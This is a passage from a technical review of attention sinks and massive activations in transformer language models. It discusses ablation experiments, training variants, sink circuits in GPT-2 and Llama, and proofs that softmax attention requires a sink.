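The mean test gave a more uniform result. With the start marker in place, setting massive activations to their means hardly changed perplexity in any model that had them. The clearest exceptions were the Gemma 3 models without the marker, where WikiText perplexity rose from 8.47 to 9.00 in the 4B model and from 14.35 to 14.91 in the 12B model. Massive activations are thus close to constant in nearly all of these models, but the models differ greatly in how much they depend on them.

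Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, but there is a weak pattern. Zeroing tends to do more damage in models whose massive activations rise quickly in the first layers, stay flat and fall quickly at the end, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B they rise in several steps, and zeroing does little harm. Gemma 7B is an exception, since it collapses without the profile seen in Llama 2 7B.

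The harmless cases are also hard to interpret, because Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations at only one layer. In Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations build up gradually over many layers, so later layers may restore them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a related effect in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, which develop massive activations in more than one stage. These activations make a single direction dominate the set of residual stream vectors. Removing one stage only partly reduced this dominance, and removing all the stages eliminated it. Unchanged perplexity can therefore mean either that the model does not need massive activations or that later layers restored them.

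In Gemma 2 9B, the effect of removing massive activations depends on the method. Zeroing them raises perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09. Leaving out the start marker also removes them but raises perplexity to 122.60. Either the model depends on the marker in other ways, or zeroing at one layer removes only part of what the marker provides.

### The sink's part of the attention output

Sun and colleagues found evidence of a constant in the attention output itself by splitting that output into two sums, one over the sink tokens (a·v_s in each head) and one over the other tokens ((1 − a)·u). They plotted both sums for Llama 2 7B on the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop. The sinks' sum looked nearly identical at every position. An appendix plots the sinks' sum for four more short prompts, such as "Did she call? I missed it." with a line break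 between the sentences, at layers 3, 15 and 30 and at positions after both sinks. Within each layer, the sums looked very similar across prompts.

The finding therefore rests on comparing plots by eye for five short prompts in one model. Sun and colleagues do not quantify how much the sums vary from query to query. In their survey, Su and colleagues omit these limits and describe the sums as nearly identical across all query positions and different inputs.

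Sun and colleagues left out the start marker, so their prompts began with different words. The sums still looked the same across prompts, which suggests that massive activations erase the difference between words. In further support, *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the sink token's value varies much less than the values of other tokens.

The similarity between queries within a prompt is weaker evidence. In a head with one sink, a·v_s always points in the direction of v_s, and the sink weight a changes only its length. Without length measurements, a plot that shows the same pattern at every position may therefore reflect only that every query reads the same value vector.

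In *KVSink*, Su and Yuan (2025) computed the average cosine similarity of the sinks' sum across tokens for each head in Llama 2 7B, and they regard the results as confirmation that the sinks add biases. But cosine similarity ignores length. In a head with one sink, a query that gives the sink 0.95 of its attention and a query that gives it 0.05 produce sums with a cosine similarity of exactly 1, although one sum is 19 times as long as the other. Su and Yuan's example prompt has two sinks, but normalisation makes the two sink vectors, and therefore their values, nearly identical, so the direction of the sum barely depends on the balance between them. The measure would be close to 1 even in a head that switched on and off.

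Whether a·v_s is constant therefore depends on the sink weight. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that attention to the sink tokens in Llama 2 7B ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. If one head covered that whole range, its a·v_s would be almost five times as long on some queries as on others. But the range includes differences between heads as well as between tokens, so each head's sink weight could still be fairly steady.

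Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues provide evidence that sink strength varies between texts. They ran 20,000 web texts through a model and compared those with the strongest sinks to those with the weakest. In Pythia 410M, the two groups' sink scores differed mainly in the middle layers, yet the model's massive activations appear at the same layer for every input. The stored numbers can evidently stay fixed while attention to them changes. Because the comparison uses the two extremes, it does not show how much the sink weight varies on typical text.

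### Whether the model needs the constant

Even a perfectly constant a·v_s would be a bias in Sun and colleagues' sense only if the model needed it. In *KVSink*, Su and Yuan describe the sinks' contribution as a bias. But they also found that the sinks' value vectors are short, and they argue that the resulting small updates help keep the massive activations stable from layer to layer, which is close to the no-op reading.

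*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports the length and direction of sink values in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The median length of the sink value was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value in the same head. Sink values pointed slightly away from other values, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. The paper concludes that the sink is not a pure no-op, because it subtracts a little of what the head usually writes.

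*Contribution Weights* (2026) also finds that sink values oppose those of ordinary tokens, and points out that a head's output can therefore be shorter when some attention goes to other tokens than when the sink receives all of it. Suppose the sink value has length 0.2 and the average of the other values, u, has length 1. If the two point in exactly opposite directions, then with attention a on the sink, the output is zero at a = 0.83 and has length 0.2 at a = 1. With a cosine of −0.15, which is closer to the measured figures, the output is shortest at a = 0.94, where its length is still 0.19. The reduction could be larger when a head spreads its attention over many tokens, because averaging removes the differences between their values and keeps what they share, which the sink value may oppose more strongly.

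These measurements show that the sink's contribution is nonzero and has a consistent direction, but not that removing it would harm the model. In the most direct test available, described earlier, Fu and colleagues deleted the first token's contribution in every head but left its massive activations in place. The small loss they found is strong evidence that the model does not need a constant in the heads' outputs, at least for average performance in the models they tested.

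Training experiments, discussed in a later section, support the same conclusion. Sun et al. and An et al. both found that GPT-2 still develops massive activations when every head has a learned constant vector to add to its output.

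## Can a sink exist without massive activations?

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the source of the massive activations in Llama 3 8B, the model's sinks disappeared too. This trained model evidently uses massive activations to form its sinks. A model trained under other conditions might form sinks without them, so the experiment doesn't show whether sinks need massive activations in general.

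### From massive activation to sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the route in Llama and Qwen models, in most detail in Llama 2 7B. The route begins in an early feed-forward block. The block multiplies its normalised input h by two matrices, applies the function SiLU to one result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix maps the product to the residual stream. SiLU(x) = x·σ(x) is close to x when x is large and positive. In that range, each output entry is approximately a sum of products of two linear functions of h, and so quadratic in h.

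In the few dimensions that carry massive activations, a single direction s dominates this function. The output in dimension k is then roughly

λ_k · (s·h)²,

with a coefficient λ_k far larger than in ordinary dimensions. Normalisation gives h a length of about √4,096 = 64, so (s·h)² equals 4,096 times the squared cosine between h and s. A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 3,300 λ_k, and one with a cosine of 0.03 gets about 3.7 λ_k, which is 900 times less. One block can therefore make one token's entries massive and leave the others ordinary. The massive dimensions share nearly the same direction s, so they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions.

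The SiLU approximation does not hold in most models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, compared SiLU's input and output at the first token in six models. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Without using the approximation, they prove that as one entry x of the block's input grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

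In Llama 3.2 1B, massive activations depend on entry 894 of the feed-forward block's input. In one example, this entry was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. When Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors, moving the largest number to entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to entry 0 or 1742 did not. The normalisation step before the block can also contribute. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this step's learned weights in Qwen3 4B amplify the first token far more than other tokens, just before the feed-forward block amplifies it again.

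At the next attention layer, normalisation brings the massive entries down to a moderate size and the rest to nearly zero, which leaves a sparse and nearly constant vector. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different sink tokens vary before the amplifying block, but their cosine similarities approach 1 after it. The key matrix then acts on only a few nonzero entries, so the sink's keys lie along one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. A head becomes a sink head if its queries lie closer to this nearly fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, which gives the sink the higher logit on most inputs. In other heads, the queries are about equally far from both, and attention depends on content.

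### Why the first token sets this off

The first token can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's value vector, and the whole attention layer multiplies its input by one fixed matrix. Training can therefore shape this matrix to turn almost any first token towards s. At later positions, the layer's output also depends on the preceding text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested tokens in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In every model, more than 98% of the vocabulary acquired massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly moved from their initial random values during training. The tokens that acquired massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

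Full stops and line breaks reach the same state by attending mostly to themselves. Their embeddings align with the normalisation's learned weights, so their normalised vectors are unusually long in the early layers, and in many heads they attend strongly to their own position. This nearly isolates them from the preceding text, much as the causal mask isolates the first token.

### Training with other kinds of normalisation

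If sinks depend on this route, blocking it during training should prevent them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests this with seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The baseline normalises the input of every block. "Sandwich" normalisation also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much one block can add. A variant normalises queries and keys instead of the attention block's input. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately, so a huge entry cannot shrink the others.

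| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalisation | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by a factor of 7 to 41, but the sink ratio fell by at most four points, and it rose with DynamicTanh. Perplexity was no worse than in the baseline.

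The size of the largest activation is an imperfect guide, because the route depends on the massive entries' share of the vector's length. If the other 4,095 entries had size 0.2, about the median in Llama 2 7B, one entry of 92 would still account for 98% of the squared length, and the sink's key could still be nearly constant. The two sandwich models may therefore use a smaller version of the same mechanism. The DynamicTanh model cannot, because it has no step that rescales the whole vector, so it is the clearest case in the table of a sink that forms by other means.

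Other training runs show that sinks and massive activations are only loosely linked. Without weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Training the baseline on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. Once massive entries make up nearly all of a vector's length, further growth hardly changes the normalised vector.

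Sinks can also form without the quadratic amplifier. When a single linear layer, which cannot square its input, replaced each feed-forward block, the sink ratio was 58.9% and the largest activation was 688. When extra attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks, the figures were 73.9% and 637. In both models, the large activations build up gradually over many layers.

Head size had a much stronger effect on sinks. When the total size of all heads in a layer was held constant, the sink ratio rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 46.0% with 32 heads of 128 dimensions. This fits the last step of the route, since a larger head has more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from other keys.

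Changes to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, can also separate sinks from massive activations. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that a modified softmax alone removed most attention to the first token, while large activations fell most when training also used a modified optimiser. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without producing outliers. They replaced the usual optimiser, Adam, with Muon. Adam scales each parameter's update separately, which makes large values more likely to collect in particular dimensions. They also gave each normalisation step a single learned scale for all dimensions, and added matrices that spread out large values from the embeddings.

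In a comparison on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,818.56 with Adam and 0.04 with the full method, while average benchmark scores were 41.5 and 41.4. Attention sinks persisted even when the full method removed the activation outliers. Park and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Bondarenko and colleagues' account, in which the model produces extreme activations so that a head can perform a no-op.

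### How sinks can cause massive activations

Ordinary training produces massive activations although sinks can form without them. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the sink itself is the cause. Training adjusts a model by sending gradients backwards through the network, and these pass through the same attention weights as the values. The gradient for the sink's value vector in one head is

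a_1·g_1 + a_2·g_2 + … + a_T·g_T,

where a_t is the sink weight at position t and g_t is the gradient for the head's output there. If 1,000 tokens each give the sink a weight of 0.7, whatever their gradients have in common reaches the sink multiplied by 700.

Normalisation can weaken this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. It divides a vector by its length, so the gradient passing back through it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to that length. A massive activation makes the vector very long but hardly affects the size of its normalised version. It can therefore offset the concentrated gradient with little disruption to the forward computation.

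Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C), with C positive. The factor is small for short vectors such as the sink's, so it weakens the gradient that passes through them. In models with 0.3 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average gradient at the next 31 tokens to 5.6 times. Massive activations shrank sharply, but the sinks remained. A model with one billion parameters behaved similarly.

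V-scale also shortens the values themselves, so Chen and colleagues trained a control, at the smaller size, that changes only the gradients. This control also kept substantial sinks and suppressed massive activations. This is good evidence that sinks help cause massive activations during training, at least in small Llama-style models.

The result is compatible with the route in finished models, where the massive activation comes before the sink, because the route describes the order of computation through the layers, while the result concerns what training rewards. Pythia's published checkpoints do not show which appears first during training, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks and massive activations both emerge at around step 1,000.

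McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, add that the length of the whole vector matters more than any single entry. In a 51-million-parameter model, removing the largest entry changed the token's root-mean-square size by only about 5%, and the gradient changed in proportion. The choice of dimensions also looks accidental, since three training runs of Pythia 410M that differed only in random seed had no dimension in common among their three largest.

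### Removing massive activations from trained models

Mao and colleagues tested the link between sinks and massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B by overwriting entry 894 of the first token's input to the amplifying block. They measured the next block's average attention to the first token over ten sentences. It was 0.89 at the entry's normal value of about 8.8 and about 0.46 at values of −7.5 or lower, including −25, where the massive activations had disappeared.

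A score of 0.46 overstates the remaining sink in short sentences. In a ten-token sentence, uniform attention would score 0.29, because the first query can attend only to the first token and the second only to the first two. The score stayed near 0.89 for every value down to about −2.5, including zero, so a value typical of ordinary tokens did not remove the sink. Other entries must help maintain it, and the values that remove it are far outside the normal range.

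*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compared three models. In each, Li fixed the three largest massive dimensions at zero or at their median before and after every layer, so later layers could not restore them.

| Model | Attention to first token (before, after) | Loss (before, after) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547, 0.550 | 3.8, 8.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.640, 0.713 | 3.4, 9.2 |
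| Llama 3 8B | 0.675, 0.049 | 3.2, 14.1 |

Fixing three random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li concludes that Llama forms its sinks through a few massive dimensions, while GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, an older normalisation method, form them elsewhere.

For Llama, Li describes the effect as surgical because attention to the query's own token and to the previous token barely changed. The results also fit a more general breakdown. In a text of 128 tokens, the length Li used, even attention would put an average of about 0.04 each on the first token and the query's own token. After the change, the measured values were 0.049 and 0.044 respectively. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they spread, was 3.84, close to the maximum of about 3.88 at this length, so the heads had apparently stopped selecting tokens. The loss of 14.1 is also worse than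 the 11.8 that a model would get by giving all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability.

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sinks survived but the models performed very badly, so losing the sink cannot have caused the damage. This makes the harm from deleting massive activations weaker evidence that a model needs what the sink adds. The test used only eight texts. It also fixed the chosen dimensions at every position, so some of the damage may come from changes to ordinary tokens.

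### The sink circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) identifies three parts that produce the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model. The first is a learned query bias, a constant vector b that each head adds to every query. The logit for token j therefore includes the dot product of b and j's key, which is the same whichever token is attending. In most heads in the deeper layers, this term is much larger for the first token than for any other.

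The second part makes the first token stand out. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with very large entries in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. The third part is the key matrix, which combines with the query bias to give those dimensions a large effect on the logit.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed each part in turn. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each and measured the average attention from the second half of each text to its first token.

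| Change | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed vectors of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the untransformed vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive dimensions | 0.367 |
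| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 0.563 |

The sink depends almost entirely on position and hardly at all on which word comes first. The query bias and the massive dimensions account for only part of it. Uniform attention would score about 0.03 here, so the 0.251 that remains without the query bias is still a strong sink.

Li set these same three massive dimensions to fixed values in GPT-2 without weakening the sink, whereas zeroing their key weights reduced it by a third. This may be because Li intervened before normalisation. With the massive entries gone, normalisation enlarges the token's remaining entries, which may also align with the query bias. Zeroing the key weights acts after normalisation, so the remaining entries stay small.

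Other architectures develop sinks without some of these parts. Llama models have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without any positional encoding. Sinks also appear in models without feed-forward layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds sinks from whatever components are available. A missing part could also have a substitute. For example, a feature that is constant across tokens could act as a query bias once multiplied by the query matrix.

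### What the bias reading still has to show

Sun and colleagues supported the bias reading mainly by showing that massive activations are nearly constant and that deleting them ruins Llama 2. Both findings concern one way of producing a sink. Models that produce sinks in other ways reach the same perplexity, so neither finding can establish what sinks in general contribute to a head's output.

The large activations may have a function of their own. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that the model uses large entries, found in the same dimensions at nearly every token, to control how strongly normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector. Removing them without a substitute harms performance. But a learned scale for each dimension, applied just before normalisation, can do much of this rescaling instead, and adding it lowered the largest activation from 1,960 to 988.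 So a model can depend on large activations for rescaling even if no head adds a useful constant.

In Llama 2, massive activations far outweigh the differences between the words that open different texts. The DynamicTanh model has no massive activations, so its sink value could vary with the first word unless training removes those differences in some other way.

That model would allow a cleaner test of the bias reading. An experimenter could leave its attention weights unchanged and replace the sink value in every head, first with its average over many texts and then with zero. If the bias reading is right, only the change to zero should do harm.

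## Do heads switch between dormant and active depending on the input?

Most of the experiments so far changed the sink's value or its massive activations, whereas the switch reading is mainly about how the sink weight varies. Guo and colleagues arrived at this reading by training a small transformer on an artificial task that needs attention for only some of the tokens.

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

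Each text in the Bigram-Backcopy task starts with a marker, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Three common characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "he" is followed by "h". After any other character, the next one is drawn at random using bigram statistics, which are how often each character follows another in a small collection of Shakespeare's writing.

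A feed-forward block can learn the bigram part, because the next character's odds depend only on the current one. Copying also requires the previous character, which only an attention head can supply. Guo and colleagues trained a model with one head and one feed-forward block on sequences of 256 tokens. After 10,000 steps, its predictions were close to the best possible. In the trained head, triggers attend to the character before them, while the other characters mostly attend to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector.

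Guo and colleagues then set the outputs of the head and the feed-forward block to zero, one at a time. Without the head, the loss on bigram predictions stayed the same, but copying became worse than random guessing. Without the feed-forward block, copying remained much better than random guessing, but bigram predictions fell to nearly chance level. This model therefore needs the head only at triggers, so its sink is both a no-op and the off position of a switch.

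### How the sink grows during training

The model solves both parts of the task almost completely within 1,000 steps. The sink's logit nevertheless keeps rising until about step 100,000, while its value vector keeps shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with the simplified model described earlier. The head adds its output directly to the scores of the possible next characters, and attending to a character raises that character's own score. Only the sink logit α and the sink value v_s change during training. The explanation has four steps:

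1. At a character that is not a trigger, the feed-forward block's prediction is already right, so anything the head takes from the text can only distort it.
2. If the sink value is small, raising α reduces the distortion. For large α, the other tokens' contribution is roughly proportional to exp(−α). The loss is lowest when this contribution is zero, so a small contribution raises the loss in proportion to its square, exp(−2α). The gradient that pushes α up is then also proportional to exp(−2α). Solving dα/dt = C·exp(−2α) gives α = ½·log(2Ct + K), where t is the training time and C and K are constants. This is the slow growth mentioned earlier.
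3. If α is large, the sink value makes up most of the head's output at these characters. Any differences between its entries favour some next characters over others, so training removes nearly all of them. What remains is close to the average of the random starting entries, repeated in every position. With 64 entries, this vector is about an eighth as long as the original one.
4. A smaller and more uniform sink value again favours a higher α, as in step 2. The process settles when all the characters that do not need the head have nearly the same high sink logit.

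Guo and colleagues call this process mutual reinforcement. It does not shrink the values of ordinary characters, because the head needs them for copying. Chen and colleagues' gradient formula, given earlier, helps explain the pressure on the sink value in step 3, since the sink collects gradient from every query that attends to it.

The theorem behind these steps has gaps. It proves that α grows when the sink value is held fixed, and that the sink value shrinks when α is held fixed. When both can change, it only identifies a set of best solutions, and these exist for every α, including values too low to produce a sink. The theorem therefore does not explain why α ended up high in the trained models. It also leaves out the loss at triggers.

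A further experiment supports the claim that softmax drives the process. Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to add up to 1. The model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, but the marker's logit did not rise and its value did not shrink.

Softmax can also concentrate attention for reasons unrelated to dormancy. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a model made only of a softmax and a value matrix. With logistic loss, training puts nearly all the weight on one item, which does not happen when a sigmoid replaces the softmax. In one version of the model, the chosen item's value vector grows without limit, whereas a sink's value vector shrinks. Rising attention to one token is therefore weak evidence that a head is becoming dormant unless that token's value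 vector also shrinks.

### The correction inside the no-op

As described earlier, the best sink value in Guo and colleagues' simplified model cancels the leak from the other tokens. In their notation, it is

v_s = c·(1, 1, …, 1) − exp(−α)·(M∘ξ).

The vector M∘ξ, called m earlier, has one entry per character, equal to the number of times that character occurs in the text (M) multiplied by the length of its value (ξ).

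Suppose the only characters are A, B and C, each value has length 2, and α is 3, so exp(α) is about 20.1. A text with three As and one B has M∘ξ = (6, 2, 0). With c = 0, the best sink value is −(6, 2, 0) / 20.1, or about (−0.30, −0.10, 0). The table shows what the head adds to the scores of A, B and C in this text and in a second text of the same length.

| Sink value | Output for A, A, A, B | Output for A, B, C, C |
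|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0.25, 0.08, 0) | (0.08, 0.08, 0.17) |
| Correction for the first text, c = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.17, 0, 0.17) |
| The same correction, c = 0.5 | (0.42, 0.42, 0.42) | (0.25, 0.42, 0.58) |

In the first text, when the sink value is exactly zero, the other tokens raise the odds of A against C by 28%. The correction cancels this increase. Setting c to 0.5 adds 0.42 to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This no-op therefore includes a small bias, since the head's output would change the probabilities if the sink contributed nothing.

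In the second text, which has different character counts, the same correction raises the distortion in the odds of C against A from 9% to 39%. The correction matters less as α rises. At α = 10, it is about 1,100 times smaller than at α = 3.

The uniform part is harmless in this model because the head writes directly to the output scores. In a deep model, later layers read the head's output first, and they may not ignore a uniform vector. Guo and colleagues also found that when they trained the feed-forward block as well, the sink value became a substantial bias instead of approaching zero. It shrank again when they passed it through an additional trainable matrix. A head can thus learn the same task with a negligible or a sizeable sink value, possibly because a trainable feed-forward block can offset a constant that the head adds.

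### The same process in OLMo 7B

Guo and colleagues looked for mutual reinforcement in a full-sized model by examining published checkpoints of OLMo 7B, from the start of training to step 449,000. They used the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and focused on layer 24, where the first token and the full stop become sinks. The sinks' value vectors shrank mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Over the same period, the gap between the first token's logit and the average logit of the other tokens grew roughly with the logarithm of training time, but they consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in language models inconclusive. A check on 128 short Wikipedia excerpts gave similar results overall.

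The norm of the first token's residual stream vector grew linearly throughout training in both OLMo and a three-layer model trained on Bigram-Backcopy with the Adam optimiser. Guo and colleagues suggest that normalisation makes the gradient for this vector very small, but Adam rescales small gradients into steps of steady size. When they used plain gradient descent instead, the large norm disappeared but the sinks remained, consistent with the evidence above that sinks do not require massive activations.

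To test step 4 of the theory, Guo and colleagues appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the same prompt and recorded the logits in layer 24 of the finished model. The logits for the two sinks varied much less than those for the other tokens. If a head's sink logit is nearly constant, the head can become active only when another token's logit rises above a nearly fixed threshold. But random tokens after two unrelated sentences give most heads little to match, so the measurement mainly covers the dormant state. The OLMo results therefore support the account of how dormancy develops, but they don't show a head switching.

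### A head that switches in Llama 2 7B

The best evidence of switching in a language model comes from head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero). Guo and colleagues plotted its attention on three random samples of code from GitHub and three of text from Wikipedia. Nearly all queries attended to the sink on the Wikipedia samples, while attention on the GitHub samples spread over other tokens in varied patterns.

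They then set the head's output to zero, and the model's loss rose significantly on GitHub but barely changed on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues show the size of these changes only in a plot.

A low attention weight on the first token does not prove that a head is active. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can also absorb surplus attention, so a head that moves its weight from the first token to a full stop may still write almost nothing. They suggest identifying all such tokens by their combination of high attention weight and low value norm. Removing head 25 raises the loss on GitHub, which shows that the head's output on code matters regardless of where it attends.

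The Wikipedia result is evidence against the bias reading for this head. Setting the head's output to zero also removes the sink's contribution, so the loss should have risen if the model needed a constant from the head on such text. The head could still be useful on a few Wikipedia tokens without this showing in a loss averaged over whole samples.

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads. Guo and colleagues show attention patterns in both domains for only three of them, all in layer 16, and removed only head 25. Unlike head 25, head 28 tends to be more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. Head 20 is dormant on some samples and active on others, with no visible difference between the domains. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads depend on context in similar ways, but they chose head 25 because its behaviour was easy to interpret. These results show that a trained model can contain such a head,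 but not how common they are. Larger surveys, such as *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), test how much models need their dormant heads.

### Switching by domain and switching by token

Head 25 appears to switch by domain, staying dormant throughout one kind of text and active throughout another. The head in the Bigram-Backcopy model switches by token, several times within one text. So does the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, described earlier.

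Averaging a head's sink weight over each text reveals switching between texts but can hide switching between tokens. Suppose one head has a sink weight of 0.95 throughout an encyclopedia article and 0.2 throughout a computer program. A second head has a sink weight of 0.95 on nine tokens out of ten and 0.2 on the tenth, in both texts. The first head's average falls from 0.95 in the article to 0.2 in the program, but the second head's is 0.875 in both, so it looks like a steady sink. Comparing tokens within the article alone would reveal only the second head's switching.

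A head that seems to switch by domain could instead be switching by token. For example, a head that responds to individual bracket tokens would be active far more often on code than on prose. Guo and colleagues compare whole samples, so their results for head 25 are compatible with either explanation.

Súkeník and colleagues roughly counted the heads that might switch by token. They looked for heads that put at least 60% of their attention on the start marker and the previous token together, with at least 10% on each, a pattern that resembles the Bigram-Backcopy head. They found it in 16% of heads in GPT-2, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B (about 130 heads) and 21% in Gemma 7B. Heads that attend to the previous token are also the first step of an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

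These percentages do not show how many heads switch, because Súkeník and colleagues pooled attention over 200 sequences of stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia text and Python code. A head that switched could qualify, whether it alternated between tokens or attended to the marker in prose and to the previous token in code. But a head could also qualify without switching, by dividing its attention in the same way at every query. The researchers also did not remove these heads to see whether the model needed them.

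### A proof that softmax attention needs a sink

These examples show that heads can use a sink to turn themselves off, but not that they have to. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable for a task modelled on such heads.

Each input in this task starts with a marker and has one trigger token at a random later position. All tokens except the marker have random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the marker. At every other position, it must output zero. The model's overall error is its largest error at any position on any possible input.

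The main theorem covers a single softmax attention head. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that, in every model with error at most η, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, every position other than the trigger puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the marker.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. The marker can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero, so its value vector has length at most η. Suppose that positions without a trigger often give an ordinary token some fixed share γ of their attention. Their output must also be close to zero. Other tokens cannot reliably cancel this token's contribution, because the model must also output zero on short texts that contain only the marker and one or two ordinary tokens. The token's value vector therefore has length at most 4η/γ. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.04.

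But the head needs the same values to compute the average at the trigger. If two ordinary tokens with different content and nearly zero values are each placed before a trigger, the correct averages differ, but the head receives almost nothing from either token. The choice of token could still change how much attention the trigger gives itself, but that change moves the output along only one direction, and Ran-Milo chooses tokens whose difference lies partly outside that direction. The head must therefore make a large error on at least one of the two inputs, which contradicts the assumption that its error is small.

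ReLU attention can perform the task perfectly with no attention on the marker. In Ran-Milo's construction, a trigger gives every token except the marker a score of 1, and the head divides by the number of these tokens to get the average. At any other position, all scores are zero, so the output is zero. Trained heads showed the same contrast. On 1,000 test inputs of 16 tokens, a softmax head put nearly all its attention on the marker at positions without a trigger, while a ReLU head put almost none there. The softmax head does this because it must distribute its attention even when the output should be zero. ReLU removes that requirement, and an explicit gate can work around it.

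The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers. It guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions without a trigger. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the marker.

For the proof to guarantee a sink in a deep model, the error must also be extremely small. The proof limits the length of certain value vectors to 2η/ε^D, where η is the error and D is the number of layers. With four layers, ε = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, the level at which Ran-Milo stopped training, the limit is 200. That is too high to rule anything out, so the proof does not guarantee a sink at this accuracy.

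### How far the theorem applies to language models

The models in Ran-Milo's theorems have no feed-forward blocks, normalisation or residual connections. They must also succeed on every input, whereas language models are trained to minimise an average loss, which allows small errors. The theorems are strong evidence about what softmax attention can express, but they do not show that any particular sink in a language model is necessary.

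Ran-Milo's theorem also cannot distinguish the no-op reading from the bias reading, because its task requires an output of zero. In a language model, a head could instead write a constant by default and a later block could subtract it, but the task rules out this solution.

Súkeník and colleagues also object to the proof's assumption that tokens keep the same vectors when they move from late positions in a long text to positions 2 and 3 of a short one. In a model with position vectors, such as GPT-2, the same word has a different vector at each position. Their own theorem allows for this difference. It assumes that the marker's value is exactly zero and that the head must output exactly zero at some tokens and copy earlier tokens at others.

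A head could in principle output zero without a sink, either by mixing values that cancel or by letting a token with a zero value attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues rule out both under two conditions. First, the tokens the head copies must cover every direction in which its inputs vary, so the value matrix cannot erase any of those directions. Second, the input vectors in each text must be linearly independent or all lie on one side of a plane through zero, so no average of them is zero. Together, these conditions prevent the value matrix from turning any average of the inputs into zero. Measurements in trained models agreed with their conditions on the geometry of the inputs and the value matrix. Training can also favour the sink. On the single-head task described earlier, every run Fesser and colleagues tested ended with a sink rather than with scattered values that cancel.

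The soft switch described earlier needs no sink because each token can attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the query's own position.

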